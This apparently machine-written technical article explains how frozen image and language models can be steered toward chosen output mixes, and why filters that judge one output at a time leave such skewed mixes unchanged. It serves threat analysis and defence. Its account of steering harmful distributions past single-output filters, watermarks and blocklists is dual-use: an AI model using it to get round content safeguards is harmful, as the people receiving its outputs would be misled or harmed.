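# Steering unmodified generative models toward harmful output distributions: the threat and the defences

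## How a frozen model can be steered toward a chosen mix of outputs

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from a large collection of examples, such as images, text or sound, and draws from it to produce new ones. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from this definition. Because the model draws from a distribution, it has no fixed answer to a request, which is easy to miss when looking at one picture at a time. If an image generator is asked a hundred times for a portrait of a surgeon, it produces a hundred different people, old and young, men and women, in proportions that depend largely on the training data.

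A frozen model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output, stay unchanged while people use it. Anyone who controls the input, the computation in progress, the random draws or the choice among finished results can still shift the proportions of different kinds of output, which is called steering. Most steering aims at a single output, such as a portrait in watercolour, but it can also aim at the mix of many outputs. This raises a safety question because a mix may be harmful even when every item in it is harmless. Published experiments use fairness-related or otherwise harmless targets, so the harmful case is an inference from them.

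Suppose that a model asked for surgeons draws men and women with equal probability. A set of 100 portraits will then contain about 50 men, and usually between 40 and 60. If someone steers the model so that it draws a man with probability 0.9, the next 100 portraits will contain about 90 men. A reviewer would have to count across many portraits to notice the change, because each one is an ordinary picture of a surgeon, with nothing false, offensive or even odd in it.

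### How the two main kinds of model draw

Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, two well-known image generators, are diffusion models. In training, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, small amounts of random noise go into a real picture over many steps until nothing but noise remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *MMD Guidance*, give the formula for one step of a standard sampler. With its constants gathered into two numbers, $a_t$ and $b_t$, it reads

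$$z_{t-1} = a_t\,z_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy picture with $t$ steps still to go (in many systems a compressed version of it, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end), $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $c$ is the prompt. The numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $\sigma_t$ follow a fixed schedule, and $\eta$ is fresh random noise. Chance enters through the starting noise and again through $\eta$, which is why the same prompt gives a different surgeon each time. Coarse structure settles before fine detail, so a face may already look clearly male or female while much of the picture is still a blur.

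A language model works through a text from left to right. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the model writes a short biography of an imaginary surgeon, the surgeon's gender may depend on a single draw, the first "he" or "she", and the rest of the text will normally agree with it. A small shift in the probabilities at that position is then enough to change the gender split across a thousand biographies.

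### Four places to act without touching the weights

The sampling formula shows where a diffusion model can be steered, and the language-model formula has a counterpart for each place.

The input is the easiest place to intervene. In an image generator, it is the prompt $c$; in a language model, it is all the text before the first new token, including any instructions the operator has placed before the user's words. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) compare their method with two that change the prompt. Fair Diffusion looks up whether a prompt contains a concept with a known bias and, if so, adds a weighted expression for the relevant attribute. ITI-Gen uses sets of reference images to learn an addition to the prompt for each category. Users of a finished service may not see these changes, because the model is only one part of the pipeline that turns an input into an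 output, along with encoders, a sampler, hidden instructions and filters.

A frozen model can also be steered through its internal state, the layers of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Parihar and colleagues work at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, called h-space. Its features separate attributes such as gender so cleanly that a linear classifier can identify them after training on a few thousand examples. At each denoising step, the method changes those features slightly to bring the predicted shares closer to the desired ones, and the frozen network continues from the altered state. The equivalent in a language model is its activations, the values that pass from layer to layer.

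A third option is to alter the sampling step and leave the network's computation unchanged. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier evaluates the half-finished image, and the sampler shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the probability the classifier assigns to the desired class. For a language model, the equivalent is to raise or lower the probabilities of certain tokens before sampling.

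Selecting among finished outputs requires no access to the model's workings. To deliver 90 men and 10 women from the evenly balanced surgeon model, someone would generate about 180 portraits, 90 of each, and discard 80 of the portraits of women, wasting the computation used to make them. Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, use a related method that wastes less computation. It assigns weights to unfinished samples and periodically replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones. They note that with images, the final set may contain near-duplicates.

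DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image model on a handful of pictures of one subject, and LoRA, which adapts a model by adding small updates to its weights, fall outside this category because they change the model's weights. The method of Parihar and colleagues qualifies because it trains a small classifier to steer the generator and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

### From one portrait to the whole set

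Steering a mix requires a way to measure it. An attribute is a property that can be counted across many outputs, such as the apparent age of a person in a portrait, and an attribute classifier is a model that assigns it to each output. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, call the classifier an "attribute oracle" and estimate the mix in a batch by averaging its probabilities across the pictures. The base distribution is the mix the model produces without steering, and the target distribution is the mix the person steering it wants. All of these numbers depend on the classifier's accuracy and categories. For example, a classifier with two genders and three age groups cannot be used to measure or steer finer distinctions.

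The target can also be defined without naming an attribute. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues use a reference set, a collection of examples that the outputs should resemble as a group, and have in mind some 50 to 100 examples. They describe a hospital that needs synthetic X-rays with the characteristics of its own equipment and a designer who wants images in the style of a brand. A reference set can have properties that its owner never listed and perhaps never noticed.

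Luan and colleagues describe a formal difference between steering a single output and steering a mix of outputs. For a single output, a function can score each picture by how well it fits the request. Scoring pictures one at a time does not in general work for a mix, because whether another portrait of a male surgeon brings the set closer to a 90/10 gender split depends on the other portraits.

One way to produce a chosen mix is to pick each portrait's class in advance. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its baseline, drawing a class at random with the target probabilities and then steering a single output toward it. Any reliable method for steering single outputs can therefore also steer a population, without generating the outputs together or comparing them.

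According to Parihar and colleagues, choosing which portraits to convert by coin flip lowers image quality. This approach, which they call sample guidance, ignores how far each portrait has already developed, so a face with strongly female features may have to become male and often comes out distorted. Their alternative, distribution guidance, denoises a whole batch together and steers only the batch's overall shares. The portraits that switch are then mostly those near the classifier's dividing line, where a small push is enough. If 40 of the surgeons have to change, any 40 would meet the target, but changing those near the line makes the pictures look a good deal more natural.

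MMD Guidance also works on a batch. At every step, the sampler moves each unfinished picture toward the reference examples, which brings the batch closer to the target. It also moves each picture away from the others in the batch, so that they don't all turn into the same picture.

### Measuring how far a mix has moved

Three measures recur in this literature. Total variation distance is the simplest. For two sets of shares $p$ and $q$ over the same categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

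$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

For the surgeons this gives ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4, which means that 40 of every 100 portraits would have to switch category to turn one mix into the other. A value of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses the logarithm of the ratio between the shares:

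$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the steered 90/10 mix from the original 50/50 mix is about 0.37, while the divergence in the other direction is about 0.51. Lai and colleagues stress that the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that occurs under $p$. If a steered model never drew a woman, the total variation distance between its mix and the balanced one would be only 0.5, but the KL divergence of the balanced mix from the steered mix would be infinite. Luan and colleagues steer by minimising the KL divergence of the generated mix from the target, and report total variation distance among their results.

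Both measures suit a short list of categories. For whole images, with their thousands of dimensions, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues note that a reliable estimate of either would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. They turn to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a function $k$ that scores how similar two items are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

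Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. The squared distance is the average similarity within $P$ plus the average similarity within $Q$, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. The choice of $k$ determines which differences the distance measures. If $k$ is 1 for two surgeons of the same gender and 0 otherwise, the squared distance in the surgeon example is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If $k$ compares whole pictures, the distance reflects lighting, pose, age and much else at once, which makes it practical for reference sets.

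### Legitimate uses, and how the methods developed

The most common reason to steer a model is demographic balance. Image models tend to depict each profession as one gender, and Parihar and colleagues let a user specify an even split without retraining the model. They also add steered images of faces from an under-represented group to a classifier's training data so that it makes fewer mistakes on that group. Luan and colleagues mention simulation and robotics, where a developer may need behaviours to appear in calibrated proportions.

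Molecular biology gives perhaps the clearest scientific case, because researchers there study the mix itself. A protein moves among several shapes, and how often it takes each one matters for understanding disease. Howard and Nüsken look at HIV-1 protease, a viral enzyme with a flap that opens and closes. Boltz-2, a diffusion model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, generates the closed shape 83% of the time and the semi-open shape 17% of the time. Laboratory measurements suggest 25% and 75%. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.58, larger than the shift in the surgeon example, and here steering moves the model closer to the evidence. X-ray crystallography records an average over all the molecules in a crystal, so when two shapes contribute to the picture, no single structure can account for it and the model has to be steered toward a mix.

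Methods for steering the mix of outputs grew out of methods for controlling single outputs. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021. A year later, Ho and Salimans removed the need for a separate classifier. In their version, the network estimates the noise with and without the condition, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two estimates. Both techniques push each sample toward a condition but don't control the resulting mix.

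In 2024, Parihar and colleagues guided whole batches toward stated shares, and Corso and colleagues published particle guidance, which makes the samples in a batch repel one another to increase variety. The papers of 2026 differ mostly in how they specify the target and how closely they match it. MMD Guidance specifies the target with a reference set instead of stated shares. Luan and colleagues objected that guidance relies on a guess at the finished picture, and that this guess is poor while the picture is still mostly noise. They instead simulate the entire denoising run, compare the final mix with the target, and work backward to adjust small pushes along the way. Razafindralambo and colleagues used a rule for revising beliefs that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1957. It changes the shares of the groups while preserving the variety within each group, so the gender split among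 the surgeons would change, but the men would look as varied as before.

Howard and Nüsken raise a more basic objection to batch guidance. Adding a push moves the mix of outputs in the right direction, but the final distribution depends on the strength of the push, and the theory gives little indication of what it will be. Their weighting scheme is meant to specify that distribution. They concede that many applications do not need that precision and that the plain push may be enough.

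None of these methods is limited to balanced outputs. To test how flexible their methods are, Parihar and colleagues also set targets of 20% women and 80% men, and Luan and colleagues tried several skewed mixes of age, gender and race. Only the list of numbers that the user supplies changes between a fair target and a skewed one. In their broader impact statement, Luan and colleagues warn that malicious users could amplify social biases or produce content that looks balanced on some attributes while hiding harmful properties elsewhere.

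## Theory: what steering can reach and why single-output filters can miss it

Probability theory largely determines how closely a frozen model's outputs can match a list of target shares, what that requires, and whether a filter that judges one output at a time can undo the steering. The mathematics is the same for harmless and harmful targets, so harmless ones are enough to work through it.

### Tilting the base distribution

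Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the frozen model produces output $x$ for a given prompt, and let $r(x)$ be a reward, a score for each output. Someone who wants high scores, but also wants outputs that still look like the model's own, can look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is a charge for moving away from the base distribution. To find the best $q$, define $Z = \sum_x p(x)e^{r(x)}$ and $q^*(x) = p(x)e^{r(x)}/Z$. Then $r(x) = \log\frac{q^*(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z$, and putting this into the objective turns it into

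$$\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, the maximum is at $q = q^*$. The solution is therefore

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This is the tilted distribution. For any two outputs $x$ and $y$, tilting multiplies the odds of getting $x$ rather than $y$ by $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$, so a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

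Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, add a parameter $\alpha$ that sets the size of the penalty and changes the exponent to $r(x)/\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a stronger tilt. They present tilting as a way to suppress undesirable content by giving it a low score. Giving the same content a high score would make it more likely, and they warn in their conclusion that such methods are dual use.

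### Raising a rare type from 1% to 50%

Suppose 1% of a model's portraits of surgeons show a bow tie (type A), and someone wants bow ties in half of them. The odds must rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. A reward of ln 99, about 4.6, for each portrait with a bow tie and 0 for every other portrait does this. Then $Z$ = 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and the new share of portraits with bow ties is 0.99/1.98, or one half.

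The KL divergence of the new mix from the old one is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. No other distribution with 50% bow ties is closer to the base by this measure. The tilt keeps the proportions within each type as they were, and any change to them would add to the divergence. Attributes that go together with bow ties do shift, however. If 90% of the surgeons with bow ties are men and the rest are evenly split, the overall share of men rises from about 50% to 70%, although nobody asked for that.

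The simplest way to sample from the new mix is rejection sampling, drawing finished portraits and discarding some at random. The person steering would keep every portrait with a bow tie and one in 99 of the others. Out of 5,000 draws, about 50 will have a bow tie and 4,950 will not, so about 50 of each are kept, or one portrait for every 50 draws. Cleverer selection cannot improve on this as long as every portrait has to be a separate draw, because it takes about 5,000 draws to get 50 bow ties. Drawing 50 times as many portraits as needed is a nuisance for someone who wants a few hundred, but it would be a serious expense for a service with millions of users.

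### When the reward belongs to the whole mix

The reward of ln 99 was right only because the base share was 1%. If the base share had been 2%, the same reward would have produced 67% bow ties. Howard and Nüsken make the general point that reaching a target distribution $\nu$ by scoring outputs one at a time requires the score $\log(\nu(x)/p(x))$, and the base probability $p(x)$ of a whole image is usually not available. This is a small obstacle for a single attribute, since bow ties can be counted in a few thousand portraits. It is a much larger obstacle when the target is a reference set of images with no list of attributes.

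Their alternative is a reward $\mathcal{R}(\mu)$ for the distribution $\mu$ as a whole, with the same charge for moving away from the base. The solution is again a tilt:

$$\mu^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\Psi(x,\,\mu^*)}$$

Here $\Psi(x, \mu)$ measures how much the reward changes when $\mu$ gains a little probability near $x$. The distribution $\mu^*$ now appears on both sides of the equation, because an output's score depends on the distribution that the scores produce. Howard and Nüsken call this a mean-field problem, a term from physics for systems in which each particle responds to the average of all the others. They prove that there is exactly one solution if mild regularity conditions hold and $\mathcal{R}$ is concave, meaning that the reward of a blend of two distributions is never less than the corresponding average of their rewards. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the average of a score $r(x)$, then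 $\Psi$ equals $r$ and the solution is the ordinary tilt.

For the bow ties, take the reward $-\lambda(a - 0.5)^2$, where $a$ is their share and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The bonus for a bow tie works out at $\lambda(1-2a)$, and the share has to satisfy

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{1}{99}\,e^{\lambda(1-2a)}$$

With $\lambda = 10$ the solution is 31%, and with $\lambda = 100$ it is 47.7%. The bonus shrinks as the share approaches one half, so the share doesn't overshoot. If the base share were 2% instead of 1%, the stronger setting would give 48.1%, while the fixed reward would give 67%. As $\lambda$ grows, the share of surgeons with bow ties approaches 50%, whereas increasing the fixed reward would push it toward 100%.

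To sample from $\mu^*$, Howard and Nüsken apply their weighting scheme to a batch of $N$ unfinished samples, called particles. The reward starts at zero and reaches full strength only at the end of the run. At every step, each particle makes the model's normal move plus a push in the direction that raises $\Psi$, based on the current weighted mix and the network's prediction of the finished outputs. The push alone does not produce the right proportions, so the method also updates the weights to correct the error. This update is circular, because the correct weights depend on how the mix is changing, and the mix changes with the weights. A few rounds of estimating and correcting usually make the two consistent. The method also periodically replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones, a step called resampling, which makes all the weights equal again. When memory limits the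 batch size, several batches can run one after another, with the finished batches included in the mix that guides the next one.

Their convergence theorem shows that, as $N$ grows without limit, averages over the weighted particles approach the corresponding averages under the target at every point of the run. The proof requires that the idealised equations have exactly one solution, and that the terms that move the particles and change the weights are bounded and limited in how fast they vary. It also requires that the error in solving the circular update vanishes as $N$ grows, and that the number of resampling rounds stays bounded.

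The theorem treats denoising as a continuous process and gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a batch of realistic size will be. For their protein experiments, Howard and Nüsken used batches of 64 and capped both the push and the weight changes to keep the run stable. They also tested the method on a ten-dimensional bell curve, where they could calculate the exact answer. The distance from the target was 0.74 with 1,000 particles and 0.29 with 30,000, compared with about 1.58 for the unsteered distribution. An image has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem is good evidence that someone can aim at an exact mix in principle, though a person who would accept anything between 40% and 60% bow ties has little need for it. Precision at practical batch sizes has to be measured by experiment.

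### What sampling access alone permits

The particle method needs gradients, which means running calculations backward through the network. Madhow and colleagues' method only needs to draw samples from each step of the generation process, in any number and without access to the weights.

It relies on a forecast of the final reward from an unfinished output $z_t$:

$$v_t(z_t) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x)} \,\big|\, z_t\big]$$

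In the bow-tie example, if an unfinished portrait has probability $\pi$ of ending up with a bow tie, this value is $\ln(1 + 98\pi)$. Tilting every step by $e^{v_t}$ produces exactly the tilted distribution at the end. Rejection sampling can do this. At each step, the sampler draws a candidate for the next state, accepts it with probability $e^{v_t - B}$, where $B$ is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again.

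The procedure is exact if the forecasts are, but it wastes a lot of computation. Once a portrait shows the surgeon with a plain collar, the chance of a bow tie is zero, so the sampler accepts each candidate with probability 1/99. It will go through about 99 candidates at every remaining step, although none of them can add a bow tie.

Madhow and colleagues replace the fixed ceiling $B$ with a learned one that depends on the current state. For the portrait with the plain collar, the ceiling drops to about zero, and the sampler normally accepts the first candidate. A parameter $\delta$ limits how often a candidate's value may exceed the ceiling. The sampler always accepts candidates that exceed it, but they still appear less often than they should, which causes the error. The method is named after the Chernoff bound, an inequality about rare events that they use to set the ceiling.

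How much computation this saves depends on when the outcome is decided. In the most favourable case, the chance of a bow tie builds up evenly over 50 steps, and about 1.08 candidates per step are enough, because 1.08⁵⁰ is roughly 50. At the other extreme, a single step decides the outcome and needs 50 candidates, but repeating one step takes much less computation than generating 50 whole portraits.

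They also prove a bound on the total variation distance between the sampler's output $\hat q$ and the output $\hat p$ of exact step-by-step rejection with the same forecasts:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat q, \hat p) \le \frac{2\delta}{(1-c)^2}\sum_t e^{J_t^* + 2\epsilon_0}$$

The constant $c$ caps the chance, from any state, that a candidate reaches the ceiling. The term $J_t^*$ is smaller when the ceiling can follow the forecasts at step $t$ more closely, and $\epsilon_0$ reflects the limited training data. This kind of bound is useful for steering a mix because total variation distance limits the error in every share. If the distance is at most 0.02, a share meant to be 50% will lie between 48% and 52%.

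A second, much weaker bound covers errors in the forecasts. It multiplies the combined forecasting error by $e^{2B}/2$, where the rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$. For the bow ties, that factor is 49.5, so guaranteeing a result within five percentage points would require a combined error of about 0.001 over all the steps, which is hard to achieve with a learned forecast. This is a worst-case bound, though, and the method may do much better in practice.

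In a two-dimensional toy problem, Madhow and colleagues rewarded a region that holds about 0.1% of the base distribution. Their learned sampler matched exact step-by-step rejection while using 5.5 times the compute of ordinary generation, compared with 69 times for the exact method. Both missed the ideal target because their forecasts were inaccurate, but selecting the best of three outputs brought the learned sampler close to it. They also asked LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. At the strongest setting, the average share of letters in the right place rose from 0.77 to 0.92. This took 1.59 times the compute of ordinary generation, while exact rejection took 12.6 times for nearly the same result. They describe these experiments as a check on the theory and leave larger tests to future work.

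The method takes little computation to run, but someone must first generate many complete runs, score the results and train a network to make the forecasts. In the largest test, that network had about 82 million parameters. The method must also return to an unfinished output and draw the next step again, which many services don't allow. A customer who receives only finished pictures can only select among them, which takes 50 draws per output in the bow-tie example.

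### What steering cannot reach

A tilt multiplies each base probability by a finite number, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Selection has the same limit, because it can only keep outputs that the model generates. Each prompt has its own base distribution.

Generative models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every token some probability unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely ones, and the random noise in a diffusion model leaves almost nothing strictly impossible. Steering is usually limited instead by how much computation it takes. With rejection sampling, the average number of draws per output kept is the target share of a type of output divided by its base share. Going from 50% to 90% takes 1.8 draws, while going from one in a million to 50% takes 500,000, even though the KL divergence in the second case is only about 6.2 nats.

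Howard and Nüsken note that changing the weights can only move probability among regions that already contain particles, and that an additional push might take particles to new regions. For example, laboratory analysis found four shapes of HIV-1 protease, but Boltz-2 generated only two. Howard and Nüsken left the other two, which together make up 18% of the measured population, out of their target.

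Changing a network's activations is less constrained than reweighting the outputs it already produces. It can lead to outputs that the unsteered model would never have produced, but they may not look right. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for steering image generators through their activations, reports that excessive steering produces images visibly unlike the model's normal output. Steering is therefore easiest and least likely to cause visible flaws when it targets things the model already produces often, most of which content filters have no reason to block.

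### Why a single-output filter leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose that a steered model produces types A and B in shares $q_A$ and $q_B$, and that a filter accepts or blocks each output on the basis of that output alone. Let $f_A$ be the fraction of type A that it passes and $f_B$ the fraction of type B. The accepted outputs of each type are then proportional to $q_A f_A$ and $q_B f_B$, and the odds among what users receive are

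$$\frac{q'_A}{q'_B} = \frac{q_A}{q_B} \times \frac{f_A}{f_B}$$

If the filter passes both types at the same rate, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, 1,000 portraits of surgeons might show 900 men and 100 women. A filter that passes 98% of each leaves 882 and 98, and one that passes half of each leaves 450 and 50. The mix is still 90/10 in both cases. Running several such filters in a row multiplies the odds by 1 each time, so the mix stays the same. Replacing each blocked portrait with a new draw doesn't change it either.

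Improving the content filter would not help, because every one of these portraits is acceptable and even a perfect filter would pass them all, leaving the 90/10 mix unchanged. To restore an even split, a filter would have to block eight out of nine portraits of male surgeons while passing all those of women. Applied to the unsteered model, the same filter would turn a balanced mix into one with 10% men. The filter cannot adapt to which model is in use, because any single portrait could have come from either.

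The proof applies only to filters with no memory. It does not cover a safeguard that keeps counts of earlier outputs, which is a population test. It also does not cover prompt checks, which may catch steering through the input but cannot detect steering by selecting finished outputs. The proof also does not establish whether a 90/10 mix of surgeons does any harm, because that depends on how the mix affects people.

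### When a filter does help

The odds formula also shows that a filter is useful when the target contains outputs that the filter can recognise. Suppose a filter is meant to block type A, catches 95% of it, and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Suppose also that steering has raised type A from 1% to 50% of outputs without changing what the outputs of each type look like. After filtering, the odds of type A are 0.05 to 0.99, so it makes up 4.8% of what users receive.

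That is a large reduction, but the filter does not cancel the steering. Without steering, type A would have been about 0.05% of the filtered outputs, so steering still makes it more than 90 times as common. The filter multiplies the odds of type A by the same factor with or without steering, so the 99-fold rise in those odds remains after filtering. The share of outputs blocked may be a more useful sign of steering, since it jumps from about 2% to 48%. An operator who records the block rate would have good reason to investigate, even if the filter was never intended to detect steering.

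In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested two image filters on models they had altered in training, not on frozen ones. One filter caught 149 of the 159 images that contained blood, and the other caught 8. For five concepts that are not unsafe in themselves, such as strawberries and eyeglasses, neither filter lowered the concept's share by more than 2.73 percentage points. They conclude that protection depends on how much the filter's coverage overlaps with the attack's target.

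### Whether existing safeguards still apply

Maiorca and colleagues take a more reassuring view of misuse, arguing that because their method does not change an image generator's weights, the generator's safety filters, watermarks and identity blocklists "continue to apply unchanged". The method trains a small network to turn a description of a concept, such as an artistic style, into adjustments to the generator's activations. It produces the adjustments for a new concept in 0.08 to 0.26 seconds, depending on the generator, while the closest earlier method needed 9 to 16 minutes.

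Some safeguards still work when a model is steered. A filter that examines finished pictures works the same way however they were made, a watermark added at the end of the pipeline is still there, and a blocklist still blocks requests for certain people. These safeguards remain useful when steering aims at content that a filter recognises, and the calculation with the 95% filter gives an idea of how useful they may be.

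But a safeguard can apply to every output without correcting the mix of outputs. All 900 male surgeons would pass the filter and carry a valid watermark, which shows where a picture came from but not the proportions in the set. An identity blocklist would have to cover the steering input as well as the prompt, since HyperTransport takes its concept from separate sentences or reference images. Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge in the same discussion that their method adds no safeguards of its own, and they expect it to carry over any stereotypes in the concept descriptions and in CLIP, the model that encodes them.

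The claim also depends on someone running the safeguards. In a hosted service, the operator controls both the activations and the filter, so customers cannot easily switch the filter off. The operator can also cap the steering strength, which in HyperTransport is a single number between 0 and 1. With a downloaded model, whoever steers the activations also decides whether to use a filter. An operator who steers its own service makes the same decision, and the unchanged weights do not protect its users.

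## Experiments with image generators

Three studies from 2026 measure how closely a frozen image generator can match a chosen mix of images with ordinary batch sizes and a limited computing budget. Each intervenes at a different point in the pipeline. Luan and colleagues add small pushes throughout the denoising run. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues alter each sampling step to move the images toward a reference set. Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026), in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, edit only the sketch the generator works from.

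These experiments steered research models, or models that anyone can download, toward mixes of age, gender and race, toward visual styles, and toward faces with glasses. None used a harmful target, a commercial service or a content filter. A person could enter a harmful target in the same way, but the results might not be as good, because a harmful type of output may be rarer in the base distribution or harder for a classifier to recognise.

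### Correcting a batch until its mix fits

Luan and colleagues ran their main tests on two generators trained on FFHQ, a large collection of face photographs. These models take no prompt, and the mix of faces they produce reflects the collection.

The method comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system to a goal with little effort. Here the system is a batch of images that the generator gradually turns from noise into faces. The sampler adds no new noise along the way, so the starting noise determines the outcome, and a program can rerun the same batch with small changes and measure their effect.

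Each round begins with the model generating the whole batch. A classifier estimates the mix, and the program calculates how a slight change to each finished face would bring that mix closer to the target. It then carries these sensitivities backward through the denoising steps, with the same calculus that trains neural networks, to find the effect of a small push at every step. After adjusting the pushes, it starts again from the same noise. The pushes $u_t$ are meant to minimise

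$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p^{\mathrm{target}}) + \frac{\rho}{2}\int_0^T \|u_t\|^2\,dt$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated mix of the batch and $\rho$ sets the charge for effort. As in the tilted distribution, there is a gain for reaching the goal and a price for departing from what the model would have done. The price favours changing faces that need only a small push. The faces influence one another only through the comparison at the end, because $\hat p$ depends on all of them. The procedure searches for pushes that satisfy conditions any optimal solution must meet, so it may settle on a good solution that is not the best one.

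For each target, Luan and colleagues generated 960 faces with and without steering. The table gives their results for the diffusion model.

| Target | Total variation distance, unsteered | Total variation distance, steered | FID, unsteered | FID, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of three age groups | 0.21 | 0.023 | 50.70 | 48.59 |
| Even split of two genders | 0.042 | 0.0052 | 50.70 | 48.37 |
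| Even split of four racial groups | 0.56 | 0.028 | 50.70 | 45.57 |
| 20/80 gender split | 0.26 | 0.0094 | 48.58 | 46.52 |
| 40/30/20/10 split of racial groups | 0.41 | 0.043 | 48.71 | 43.03 |

The change in race is the most striking. The initial distance of 0.56 from an even four-way split means that a single group made up about 81% of the faces. After steering, no group was more than about three percentage points from 25%. The skewed targets worked nearly as well as the even ones, which confirms experimentally that the method is not specific to fair targets. The second generator, which uses a related technique called flow matching, gave similar results. Its distance for race fell from 0.57 to 0.024.

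If a balanced generator drew 960 faces independently, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.018 for three groups and 0.022 for four. The steered results for age and race are close to these values. For gender, the steered distance of 0.0052 is below the average of about 0.013 expected from independent draws. The steered mix is more even because the method balances each small batch, which reduces random variation.

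Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing generated images with reference images, using features computed by an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better. The steered faces have lower scores than the unsteered ones, but FID compares whole collections, so a closer match in the mix can lower the score even if no individual face looks better. In a separate test on small pictures of objects, Luan and colleagues drew the reference images in the target proportions, so a correct mix directly improves the score. The safer conclusion is that steering did not visibly worsen image quality as measured by FID.

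The same classifier apparently both steered the faces and scored them. Luan and colleagues describe only one attribute classifier for the face tests, a small network they trained themselves, and mention no other for measuring total variation distance. One of their additional fairness scores is defined using the steering classifier's output. This is a weakness because a method that follows a classifier's gradients may exploit its mistakes, changing a face enough to flip the label without changing what a person would see. The sample pictures do show altered wrinkles and face shapes, so the effect isn't purely an artefact. But Luan and colleagues report no count by human raters or an independent classifier, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 0.56 to 0.028 a viewer would notice.

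The race figures also depend on a second classifier. The collection had no race labels, so Luan and colleagues used an existing classifier to label the photographs, then trained their own on those labels. One of the four race groups combines White, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic faces. The researchers also tuned the method separately for each target and chose the settings with the lowest total variation distance, so the table shows the method's best results.

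To test whether simulating the whole run was worthwhile, they gave the same goal to particle guidance, the batch method of Corso and colleagues. That version corrects the batch at each step using a guess at the finished pictures. It reduced the distance for race only from 0.56 to 0.37, and FID doubled to 104.4. For one skewed racial mix, FID rose to 253. Someone who used this method to save compute might get part of the shift they wanted, but the loss of quality would be much easier to spot.

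Steering becomes less precise as the number of categories grows. When Luan and colleagues controlled age, gender and race together, in 24 combinations, the distance from an even mix fell from 0.57 to 0.11. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images of 100 kinds of object, steering toward an even mix removed about two thirds of the distance with five broad categories but only a quarter with all 100. The batch has to be large enough to represent the mix, and Luan and colleagues got the best results with about five to ten times as many images as categories. Larger batches gave slightly worse results, as Parihar and colleagues had also reported.

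### Pulling images toward a reference set

MMD guidance, the method of Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, takes its target from a reference set. After each ordinary sampling step, it moves every unfinished image $z_i$ in a batch of $B$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{2}{BN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla k(z_i, r_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{B^2}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\nabla k(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the reference images in the compressed form that the generator works with, and $k$ is the similarity score from the definition of maximum mean discrepancy. The gradient $\nabla k$ is the direction in which $z_i$ becomes more similar to the image it is compared with. The first sum therefore pulls the image toward the reference set, and the second, which is subtracted, pushes it away from the rest of the batch.

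When Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues removed the repulsion in their synthetic tests, the samples bunched together in a small region. The researchers also report a similar ablation on face images.

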